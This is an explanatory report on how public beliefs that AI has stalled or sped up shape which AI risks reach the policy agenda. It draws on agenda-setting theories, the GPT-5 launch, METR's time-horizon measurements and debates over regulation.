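# How perceived plateaus and surges in AI capability shape which AI risks reach the policy agenda

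## What does it mean for an AI risk to reach the policy agenda?

A perceived plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a widespread belief that AI systems have stopped improving, or nearly stopped. A perceived acceleration is a widespread belief that they are improving faster than expected. Governments cannot work on every danger at once, and officials tend to give less time to a danger they think is decades away than to one they expect next year. Beliefs about the pace of AI, whether or not they are correct, may therefore change which AI risks governments take up. These beliefs have swung more than once since the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

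The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. It is narrower than public discussion, which covers far more problems than any government has time for. A problem can stay on the agenda for years, through hearings, reports and speeches, without leading to a law. Within government, the American political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the problems officials are paying attention to from the much smaller set that is up for a decision.

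Each level has its own evidence. Polls and press coverage show what the public is discussing, hearings and agency reports show what officials are attending to, and votes and signatures show what became law. Moving from one level to the next is hard. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) lists limited bandwidth, scarce resources, competing demands and political disagreement among the obstacles to getting an issue onto an agenda. Reaching the agenda may still not lead to adoption. A congressional committee can hold a hearing in a morning, but a statute needs majorities in both chambers and usually a president's signature.

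### Frontier risk and present harm

Frontier risk is possible large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. For example, a model might know enough biology to help a person with little training turn a dangerous virus into a weapon. Present harm is harm from AI systems already in use, such as the discriminatory algorithm that British officials used in processing visa applications. Stix and Maas (2021) list the pushback against that algorithm among the incidents that have influenced AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*.

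Some risks fall under both headings. A criminal who uses an ordinary chatbot to write convincing scam emails and steal the password to a company's network is doing present harm. If the same criminal directed one of the most capable models against a country's hospitals or power grid, that would be a frontier risk, although the aim and many of the steps would be the same. The boundary also moves, since a cheap model may later be able to do what only the strongest model can do this year.

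The academic debate has more often divided AI risks by time, into near-term and long-term concerns. Stix and Maas call that split fuzzy, and point out that near-term effects in surveillance, job automation and military use are likely to grow more disruptive as capabilities rise. The distinction between frontier risk and present harm is slightly different, because it depends on which systems cause the harm and on what scale, rather than on when it occurs. Still, most frontier risks depend at least partly on future model capabilities, so any theory of how problems reach the agenda has to account for problems that have not fully happened.

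### Kingdon's three streams

Most research on agenda setting now starts from Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon built on the older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and people with decisions to make move separately and combine in unplanned ways. His multiple streams framework has three streams of activity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as distinct in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*.

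The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention. People put up with many bad conditions without thinking the government should fix them. In Kingdon's sense, a condition becomes a problem when officials come to think they should act on it. Three things push them toward that view: a change in an indicator such as a death rate, a sudden event, or feedback that an existing programme is failing.

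A danger that depends on models nobody has built yet has no death rate and no failing programme to draw officials' attention. Officials instead judge frontier risk largely by their impression of how fast AI is moving, much as they use accident statistics to judge road safety. They get that impression from new products, test scores and the forecasts of people they trust. When it changes, the problem seems to grow or shrink, even if nobody has been harmed.

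In the policy stream, academics, civil servants, think tanks and legislative staff put forward proposals, criticise them and recombine them. Kingdon called the result a "primeval soup". Proposals do better if they look technically feasible and affordable, and if they fit the values of the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office, so an election can change it suddenly.

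A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of being taken up. A crisis or a change of government can open one. Someone then has to connect the streams, a job Kingdon gave to policy entrepreneurs. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, quotes his definition of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may be lobbyists, legislators, researchers or campaigners. In practice they already have a favoured solution and, when attention turns to a problem, argue that their solution answers it.

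Once a problem has attracted attention, it is already too late to start devising a solution, according to *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention often shifts to another problem before officials have had time to consider options from scratch, and that most policy windows close before anyone exploits them. A policy analyst interviewed by Kingdon, and quoted in *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022), compared people seeking change to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who must be ready to paddle before it comes.

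The Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, draws on Kingdon's book to explain why policy windows close. Its reasons include the passing of a crisis, the departure of a key person, the failure of any single alternative to emerge, and a feeling that the problem is fixed or that the effort is going nowhere. It seems that the window for frontier risk can also close when officials decide that the danger is further off than they had thought, even if nobody has solved the problem and no crisis has passed. A perceived plateau in AI capability could have this effect.

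Signé describes a later version of the framework, by Herweg and colleagues, that has two separate windows. In the agenda window, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, they have to get the proposal through party bargaining and past anyone with a veto. A government can therefore respond to an AI scare with a detailed bill and still fail to pass it, because passage depends on votes and on who controls the legislature, which the scare may not have changed.

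The framework's metaphors are so flexible that they can fit almost any outcome after the fact, which is a well-known weakness. DeLeo and colleagues counted 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the main chapters on the theory, but only 334 stated in their abstracts that they were applying it. Critics have complained for years that even the scholars who apply it use its terms inconsistently. Signé reports that Cairney and Zahariadis tried to address these problems with propositions that researchers can measure. For example, a problem's chances improve when an indicator changes suddenly, and a proposal's chances improve when it has been shown to be feasible and organised opposition is weak.

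### Bursts, cycles and shocks

Kingdon explains how an issue gets attention at a particular time, but he is less helpful on why most policy hardly changes for years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took up that question in the early 1990s with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which starts from the limits of government attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) argue in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a government can process thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own small community of specialists, while Congress as a whole and the president handle one or a few at a time. Policy on an issue moves in small steps while it stays with specialists, and large changes tend to come when the issue reaches the top of government.

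An issue often stays with specialists because of what the theory calls a policy monopoly, in which one set of institutions controls the subject and a widely shared image justifies that control. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had an image of economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage, outsiders felt entitled to intervene and the monopoly began to collapse.

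Federal crime policy in the 1960s shows a burst from start to finish. The federal government had played a modest part in criminal justice until press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to specialists. Crime itself was rising in those years, but Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which of the three trends drove the others, since each reinforced the rest. Any attempt to show that beliefs about AI caused a change in policy will face the same difficulty.

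Punctuated equilibrium implies that official attention to a risk that depends on future capability will not follow the technology smoothly. Years of steady improvement may bring no response, and then a fairly modest development may set off a rush to act. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to a sandpile, on which one more grain sometimes starts a landslide. Agencies and rules created during a burst of attention tend to stay after the public has moved on, so a body set up to test advanced AI models could outlast the alarm that produced it. Because the United States makes policy in many places, a proposal that fails in Congress may succeed in a state legislature.

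Two decades earlier, in a 1972 article about environmentalism, Anthony Downs had described how public concern about a problem rises and fades. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists, but few people notice it apart from its victims and some specialists. In the second, the public discovers the problem with alarm and feels very confident that it can be solved. In the third, people realise what a solution would require, and from whom. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart and others get bored. In the last, which is long, the issue gets only occasional attention, but the institutions founded in the enthusiastic phase carry on. Simonpoli (2023) uses the cycle to explain why deaths in the Mediterranean and the war in Ukraine lost airtime while both continued.

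Downs thought a problem most likely to go through this cycle if it hurts only a minority, arises from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and is no longer dramatic. Frontier risk fits the first two conditions well. Its worst forms have hurt nobody yet, and the industry that produces it also produces services that a great many people like. The risk is dramatic at first, but a warning repeated for three years without a catastrophe becomes dull. Downs's account therefore suggests that interest in frontier risk will decay even if AI never slows down. This makes it hard to attribute a fall in attention to a perceived plateau, because boredom would produce much the same decline. If capability surges again, renewed alarm would support the plateau explanation, since boredom alone gives no reason to expect it.

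Shocks can interrupt the decay. Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, such as earthquakes and oil spills, which he and a co-author define as sudden, relatively uncommon, usually harmful and confined to a particular place. Birkland found that such events do not open policy windows by themselves. Their effect varies with how much interest the public already had, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to take advantage of them.

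Catastrophes from frontier AI are, by definition, mostly still hypothetical, so other events have to serve as focusing events, such as a startling product, a laboratory demonstration or a public warning from a famous scientist. These events are sudden, but they seldom have identifiable victims or a location, and experts can dispute what they prove. Birkland's conditions suggest that they will work as focusing events only where an audience already takes the danger seriously and advocates already have their material prepared. Present harms should have an advantage, since a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, for example, has a named victim and a cause that a newspaper can explain in a paragraph. The first few years of US federal AI policy provide some evidence on whether they do.

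### The federal agenda before ChatGPT

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied Kingdon's framework to the documents in which the US government worked out its early position on AI. Schiff started with the 66 "key strategic documents" from January 2016 to December 2020 on the government's website, AI.gov, and removed one duplicate and two that hardly dealt with AI. The remaining 63, mostly from the executive branch, were strategies, technical reports, budgets, requests for information, ethical principles and international agreements.

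Schiff read about 2,300 pages and tagged more than 4,100 paragraphs for the policy problems, solutions, focusing events, indicators and broad frames in them. Schiff then weighted each document equally so that long reports would not dominate the totals. Most of the tags were also sorted by two rival ideas of what technology policy is for. "Traditional" tags concerned growth, research, the skilled workforce, security and international competition, while "transformative" tags concerned social goals such as fairness, inequality and human rights. Schiff put some topics, including privacy, safety and transparency, in a hybrid class because officials so often treated them as ways to get people to adopt AI.

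Traditional concerns dominated the problem stream, accounting for nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents and 84% of the indicators. Forty documents referred to at least one traditional focusing event and ten to a transformative one. By then the press had covered present harms such as biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and fatal crashes of self-driving cars. Birkland's work would lead one to look for events of this kind, but hardly any of them appeared in the documents.

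Economic and geopolitical matters together supplied most of the events and indicators, but the documents' main theme was usually innovation. Schiff found that 59 of the 63 documents framed AI in terms of innovation, 57 in terms of ethics and 37 in terms of geopolitics. Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in only four.

| What Schiff measured | Leaning to growth, security and competition | Leaning to social and ethical goals |
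|---|---|---|
| Share of focusing events | nearly 96% | about 4% |
| Share of indicators | 84% | about 16% |
| Documents with at least one such focusing event | 40 | 10 |
| Documents with at least one such indicator | 31 | 13 |

Ethics became even less prominent between the statement of principles and the recommendations. Forty-one documents raised fairness or bias, but all five transformative problems together made up only about 16% of the problems tagged. Cooperation (overwhelmingly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training together accounted for 53% of the mentions of solutions. Twenty-four documents made concrete calls for engaging the public, generally in far less detail than the plans for consulting experts.

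Schiff offers three explanations, two of them from Kingdon's policy stream. First, officials doubted that some ethical aims were technically feasible. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, recorded broad agreement that ethics must enter AI standards but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Second, some aims went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Calls to retrain workers were common, but calls for redistributive taxes or a stronger safety net were so rare that Schiff left them out of the analysis of solutions. Third, general statements about ethics narrowed when they reached agencies with fixed habits and powers. The highway safety regulator could readily deal with the safety of driverless cars, but no comparable agency had a remit for inequality. Schiff presents these explanations as provisional and allows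 that weak advocacy or the balance of political interests could also account for the pattern.

Frontier risk received little attention. Artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, came up fewer than 63 times in 2,300 pages, too rarely for Schiff to keep it as a category. The warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were also nearly absent. Officials did refer to technical advances and to AI programs' victories at chess and Go, but Schiff's scheme groups these references with the traditional concerns, as signs of what could be gained from AI and who might gain it first. Fast progress can evidently reach the policy agenda even when fears about it do not.

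The study is limited because one person did all the coding and the government chose the documents, which therefore show the priorities it wished to display. The sample mostly excludes Congress, whose response to public attention Schiff examined in a separate 2024 study. Schiff also used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. The study's categories do not match frontier risk and present harm exactly, since misuse by hostile actors counts as traditional but could belong to either. The study does establish fairly well that by 2020 the American government had adopted the vocabulary of AI ethics but had few detailed measures to go with it.

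### Three predictions

Put together, these theories yield three predictions that the record since 2022 can test.

The first prediction is that official attention to frontier risk rises and falls with the perceived pace of AI. This follows from the problem stream, where beliefs about pace take the place of the missing casualty figures. Hearings, speeches, summits and executive orders on frontier risk should become more frequent after periods when people believe AI is accelerating, and rarer after periods when they believe it has stalled. Periods when belief and measurement disagree are the best test, because attention should then follow belief. The prediction fails if attention changed before belief did, or if it followed elections and held steady when the mood about the technology changed.

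The second is that present harms gain attention when frontier risk loses it. Hilgartner et al. model public attention as a limited resource. Each arena, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has room for only so many social problems, so they compete for places. If AI as a subject gets a roughly fixed number of hearings and headlines, then less talk of catastrophe leaves more room for deepfakes and discrimination.

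Another serious possibility is that the two kinds of concern rise together or move independently. They would rise together if alarm of any sort drew officials to AI, where they then discovered its other problems. Stix and Maas argue for something close to this as a strategy. They warn that advocates who treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum may damage their own standing, and that officials may come to see them as just more interest groups. Their favourable precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists and lawyers agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Their cautionary one is the public quarrel among nanotechnology experts in the early 2000s. Baumgartner and Jones provide a basis for expecting the two concerns to move independently. Attention is scarcest at the top of government, where issues wait their turn, and much less scarce among specialists. One committee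 can work on chatbots and children while another works on biological weapons, without either taking time from the other. Simple counts can partly separate these possibilities. If the concerns compete, present harms take a growing share of a roughly constant total. If they rise together, the total itself expands and contracts. If they move independently, the two series show no relation.

The third prediction is that what passes in a window depends on which proposals were ready beforehand. Perceived pace may open the window, but by then it is too late to begin drafting, so officials will turn to measures that are already written and familiar to policymakers. Schiff's documents, which contain many ethical principles but few instruments for carrying them out, fit this prediction. It is easy to confirm in hindsight, since almost any law can be traced to some earlier report. A fair test therefore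 also has to cover proposals that were ready but failed, and any major AI measures that were both drafted from scratch and adopted within a single burst of attention. Several measures of the second kind would count heavily against the prediction.

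## How do people come to believe that AI has stalled or sped up?

Most people, including officials, judge AI progress by product launches, the press coverage of them and their own experience with a chatbot, and hardly anyone compares a model with one released three years earlier. The resulting impressions often track real progress, but they can differ from it for months.

### From a product launch to a general belief

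People form expectations of a new AI model before it launches, and its name can shape them. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, numbers its main models, and the early numbers marked very large steps. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI. According to Pandey, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about a hundred times as much computing power as the model before it for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. GPT-5 did not, but many people expected a leap of the same size from the name alone.

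OpenAI chose which model to call GPT-5. In December 2024 it announced a "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, which beat earlier records on some of the hardest science and programming tests by double-digit margins. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* suggests that OpenAI could have called that model GPT-5. The public would then probably have seen a breakthrough in December 2024 and a routine update in August 2025, even though the technology would have been the same.

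Company leaders raised expectations further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likened using GPT-5 to having a PhD adviser on any topic. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport recalls similar claims from rivals, such as Mark Zuckerberg's statement that superintelligence was "now in sight".

When a new model arrives, people compare it with what they used recently. This helped OpenAI in late 2022, because most people who tried ChatGPT had never used anything like it, although the underlying technique was nearly a year old. GPT-4 followed within months and astonished them again. Competitors then began to release strong models almost every month, so each new one was only slightly better than the best of the others. Progress over a year could be as large as before even if no single launch showed it.

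Test scores might correct this impression, but tests become saturated: a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has no room for another big gain. Researchers replace saturated tests with much harder ones, which ordinary users find difficult to relate to anything they do. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how leading models score between 0 and 5% on a new test and soon pass 20%, because AI companies make the test a training goal. Few people who use ChatGPT for email would notice that it had improved at extremely abstract mathematics.

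Journalists then have to explain what a launch means, and "a wall" or "a breakthrough" makes a better headline than "roughly on trend". They also tend to call commentators who already hold strong views, so a launch often seems to confirm what somebody has been predicting for years. By the time the story reaches people who do not follow AI, it usually leaves out which test, earlier model and product version were involved.

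### November 2024: trouble with bigger models

The first widespread belief that AI had plateaued began with news reports about unreleased models. After GPT-4, most of the industry expected progress to continue through scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In November 2024 The Information, then Reuters, then Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. The public could not try those models, so it had to rely on what insiders told reporters.

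One of those insiders was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, who now said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued. TIME pointed out that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, stood to benefit if model size mattered less, because it had less money and computing power than its rivals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, told the magazine that AI had finally "hit a wall", as he had warned since 2022.

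In a careful reply that December, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that it was too early to say scaling had stopped working. They also saw the industry's sudden change of mind as a reason to distrust its forecasts in either direction, since company leaders tend to make predictions that suit their commercial interests.

By then, according to Willison's (2024) summary of the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the industry had already replaced model scaling with "inference scaling" as the expected route to progress. Inference scaling means letting a model use more computing power on each answer instead of training a larger model. Narayanan and colleagues expected it to bring quick gains that would be larger in some fields than in others. They also argued that economic effects depend only weakly on better models and more on how quickly products are developed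 and adopted.

The essay has held up well. OpenAI announced its record-breaking reasoning model in the same month, and progress in 2025 was fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The November reports were probably right that bigger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains, but readers were wrong to treat a problem with one method as a problem with AI in general.

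### August 2025: GPT-5

GPT-5 seemed to confirm that AI progress was slowing. On several coding tests it did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3, and it did much worse than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, said "we are seeing the plateau", and Marcus spoke of diminishing returns. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown. The New Yorker published Newport's article on what would happen if AI did not get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

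OpenAI also handled the launch badly. It withdrew its older models without warning, there were technical faults, and users often could not tell which version was answering them. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, one of the withdrawn models. These were serious failures in a consumer product, but they were weak evidence of how fast the technology was improving.

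A writer at Transformer first called GPT-5 "surprisingly incremental" but later decided that this reaction was too hasty. OpenAI had aimed for a cheap model that many people could use and had not attempted another hundredfold increase in pretraining. GPT-5's fairly small improvement was therefore weak evidence about what a much larger training run would achieve.

Obsolete made a more basic objection, that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old while remembering how GPT-4 had stood out against much older technology. New Scientist's reporter did compare generations. When Obsolete asked for the evidence, the reporter cited MMLU, a broad quiz of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table adds estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how long a software task each model could handle.

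| Model | Released | MMLU | HumanEval | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 44% | 0% | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86% | 67% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | a few points above GPT-4 | 93.4% | 2 hours 17 minutes |

GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, but even a perfect score would have put GPT-5 only 14 points above GPT-4. Comparing error rates is fairer. GPT-3 got 56% of answers wrong and GPT-4 got 14% wrong, a fourfold reduction. Another fourfold reduction would have left 3.5% wrong and added only about 10 points, so an equally large improvement would have looked a quarter of the size. GPT-5 gained less than that, but near a perfect score, a few hard or ambiguous questions can determine the result.

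HumanEval is a clearer example of how the choice of measure can make progress look slower or faster. GPT-4 gained 67 points and GPT-5 only 26, but GPT-4 cut the failure rate to a third, from 100% to 33%, and GPT-5 cut it to a fifth, from 33% to 6.6%.

METR's measure, introduced by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), has no fixed maximum, which makes it more useful for comparing models released years apart. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to complete several kinds of task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It reflects how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the AI works, since the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

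By METR's figures, GPT-4's time horizon was 33 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was about 27 times GPT-4's. Obsolete read this as a possible relative slowdown, while noting that the second interval was shorter, 29 months against 34. But the time horizon doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so by this measure progress was slightly faster in the second interval.

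Most users compared GPT-5 with its rivals, which gave a very different number. In *tdko's Shortform*, notes on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) listed METR's estimate for Grok 4, the previous record holder, as 1 hour 50 minutes, and GPT-5 improved on that by only a quarter. Users who felt that GPT-5 was slightly better than its rivals were right, but a model released a few weeks after a strong competitor will nearly always be only slightly better, however fast the field is moving.

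Ratios of time horizons can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall within that easy range, compared with about a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Allowing for this, the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been somewhat smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It is still very hard to call the later advance a stall, because GPT-5 went well past the easy range.

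The episode also shows that a story can persist after the evidence for it has been corrected. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, as saying that it made sense to focus on AI's applications rather than on abstract ideas such as artificial general intelligence. It left out his next sentence, which said that the technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly", and restored it after he complained. By then the idea that GPT-5 had failed was already common in Washington, where the White House's AI adviser had drawn his own conclusions two days after the launch.

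### How a chart produces the opposite belief

METR's chart of time horizons has also helped persuade people that AI is speeding up. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about twelve times GPT-5's figure from fifteen months earlier, although the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

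The chart has spread far beyond the specialists who can interpret it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". People post screenshots of it and suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a new result had moved the mood among AI watchers "from feverish to panicked" by February 2026.

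METR claims much less for its time-horizon chart. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that carries the chart, explains that nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that they are self-contained with clear criteria for success. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task might take a new hire two hours and an experienced employee much less. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work, most of which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Elsewhere METR (2026) notes that none of its tasks includes a back-and-forth with a person, so it cannot say whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace somebody on a three-year project.

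Time horizons are becoming harder to measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, it warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, a plausible systematic error in the human timings would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore better evidence that progress is fast than that a model can do 27 hours of work.

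Specialists can also come to believe that AI has sped up because of evidence that the public cannot examine. In early November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that the finding led many readers to expect very powerful AI sooner. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. As in November 2024,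 people outside the companies had to decide how far to trust accounts of systems they could not test. This time the account was considerably stronger because it came from an independent evaluator that had seen the evidence.

### What the plateau view gets right

People who believed in a plateau in 2024 and 2025 had good reasons for some of their claims. Newport mainly argued that after GPT-4, companies kept enlarging their models in pretraining but gained less from it, so they turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this view, post-training could improve products without producing another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

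Some people who expected rapid progress were also disappointed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that much larger training runs might take AI to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically, so progress had sped up but without the very large jumps that bigger runs might have brought. GPT-5 was much less impressive at higher reliability. The longest tasks it completed 80% of the time took a person about 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best model.

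Newport's expectation of limited gains has not held for tasks with checkable answers, where the time horizon has since grown from hours to more than a day. It has held up better for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models have still improved on such tasks, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" now.

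The gap between test scores and useful work remains wide. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that, on every task tried, six leading models all fell short of the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees. They included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of test scores.

Naam (2026) makes the sharpest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drawing on figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance in their own work. Naam used Epoch's index to estimate that the best models of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Critics have also objected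 that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but even a large correction would leave a big gap. OpenAI's internal figure rose between June and October, though far more slowly than the extrapolated one.

Companies that buy AI have had a similar experience. Marcus told Newport that few of them were calling 2025 models much more useful than 2024 ones, despite the better scores. Obsolete rejected the idea of a plateau but cited METR experiments in which AI tools slowed some programmers down, though the programmers thought they were working faster. It also cited METR's finding that code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before it was usable. AI models can therefore improve a lot on tests while the firms that use them see small gains, and executives who report those small gains are not mistaken.

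### Stalled models, slow adoption and expensive shares

People often use "AI slowdown" to describe any of three beliefs. One is that the models have stopped improving. Another is that firms are slow to adopt them or get little from them. The third is that investors have paid too much for AI companies, which is what people usually mean by an AI bubble. Each of these can be true when the other two are false, and each requires different evidence.

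Coverage of GPT-5 conflated AI capability with AI investment. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, but it also recalled the AI investment boom of the 1980s, which ended in a crash. OpenAI's customers did not seem to share the disappointment. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 launched, and Altman said that business demand for the company's models doubled afterwards.

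Talk of an AI bubble began before GPT-5. In November 2024, the month of the scaling reports, the Taipei Times (2024) observed that the six largest American technology companies connected with AI had gained US$8 trillion in market value over two years, while returns for their customers were taking longer to appear. It argued that new technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve and that a pause in the hype could be useful. But the early part of such a curve looks just like steady exponential growth. METR reports that it has seen no sign of the time horizon's growth slowing, and that small differences in the data would put the eventual ceiling almost anywhere.

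Share prices can even fall because AI has improved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was nearly as good as the best American ones, and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. Investors feared that a strong, cheap competitor would cut the profits of the companies they owned.

The three beliefs diverged more clearly in the autumn of 2026 than in any earlier period. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Two weeks after the 5 November fall, METR published its finding that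 time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

Investors had reasons to sell that had little to do with the quality of the models. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, by Reuters, listed worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The second worry concerns adoption, and the other two concern the cost of building. Investors can lose money on a technology that works very well if they build too much of it, borrow too heavily or face competition that drives prices down. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the price of processing a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) fell from $37.50 to $3.44, so sellers had to sell far more tokens to earn the same revenue.

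A person who reads about the share falls and concludes that AI has stalled has therefore moved from the third belief to the first without evidence. This mistake can change which risks seem urgent. Slow adoption gives officials a reason to expect fewer job losses for now, but it is much less reassuring about a frontier risk such as a major cyberattack, because one capable model and a few skilled criminals could be enough to carry one out.

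## Why does the same belief about AI's pace support opposite policies?

A person's position on AI regulation depends on whether they think AI has stalled or sped up, but also on where they think the danger lies and whether they think rules would reduce it. People who agree about the pace often disagree about the danger or the rules, so they ask governments for opposite things.

### If AI has stalled

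The simplest argument from a plateau is that governments can leave AI alone. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, published this argument in an attack on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems kill most of humanity in 2030. The writer argued that every research field eventually reaches diminishing returns because researchers solve the easier problems first. AI had probably reached that stage, the writer said, and its progress was slowing but had not stopped. Requiring licences for developers and limiting computing power would therefore be a response to speculation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, drew a similar lesson from GPT-5 in August 2025.

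The writer contrasted this remote danger with the costs firms already bear. Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, estimated that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion, and that one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. Large companies can absorb these burdens more easily than startups, so the rules tend to protect incumbents.

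Only half of this case, the claim that the danger is remote, depends on the pace of AI. That claim rested on evidence that the writer called preliminary, and METR's later measurements are evidence against it. The other half rests on Rinehart's estimates, which cover existing rules and leave out the strict limits on research that safety advocates want, so they would be just as high if AI were accelerating. Even a real slowdown would mainly reduce the risk of waiting to regulate.

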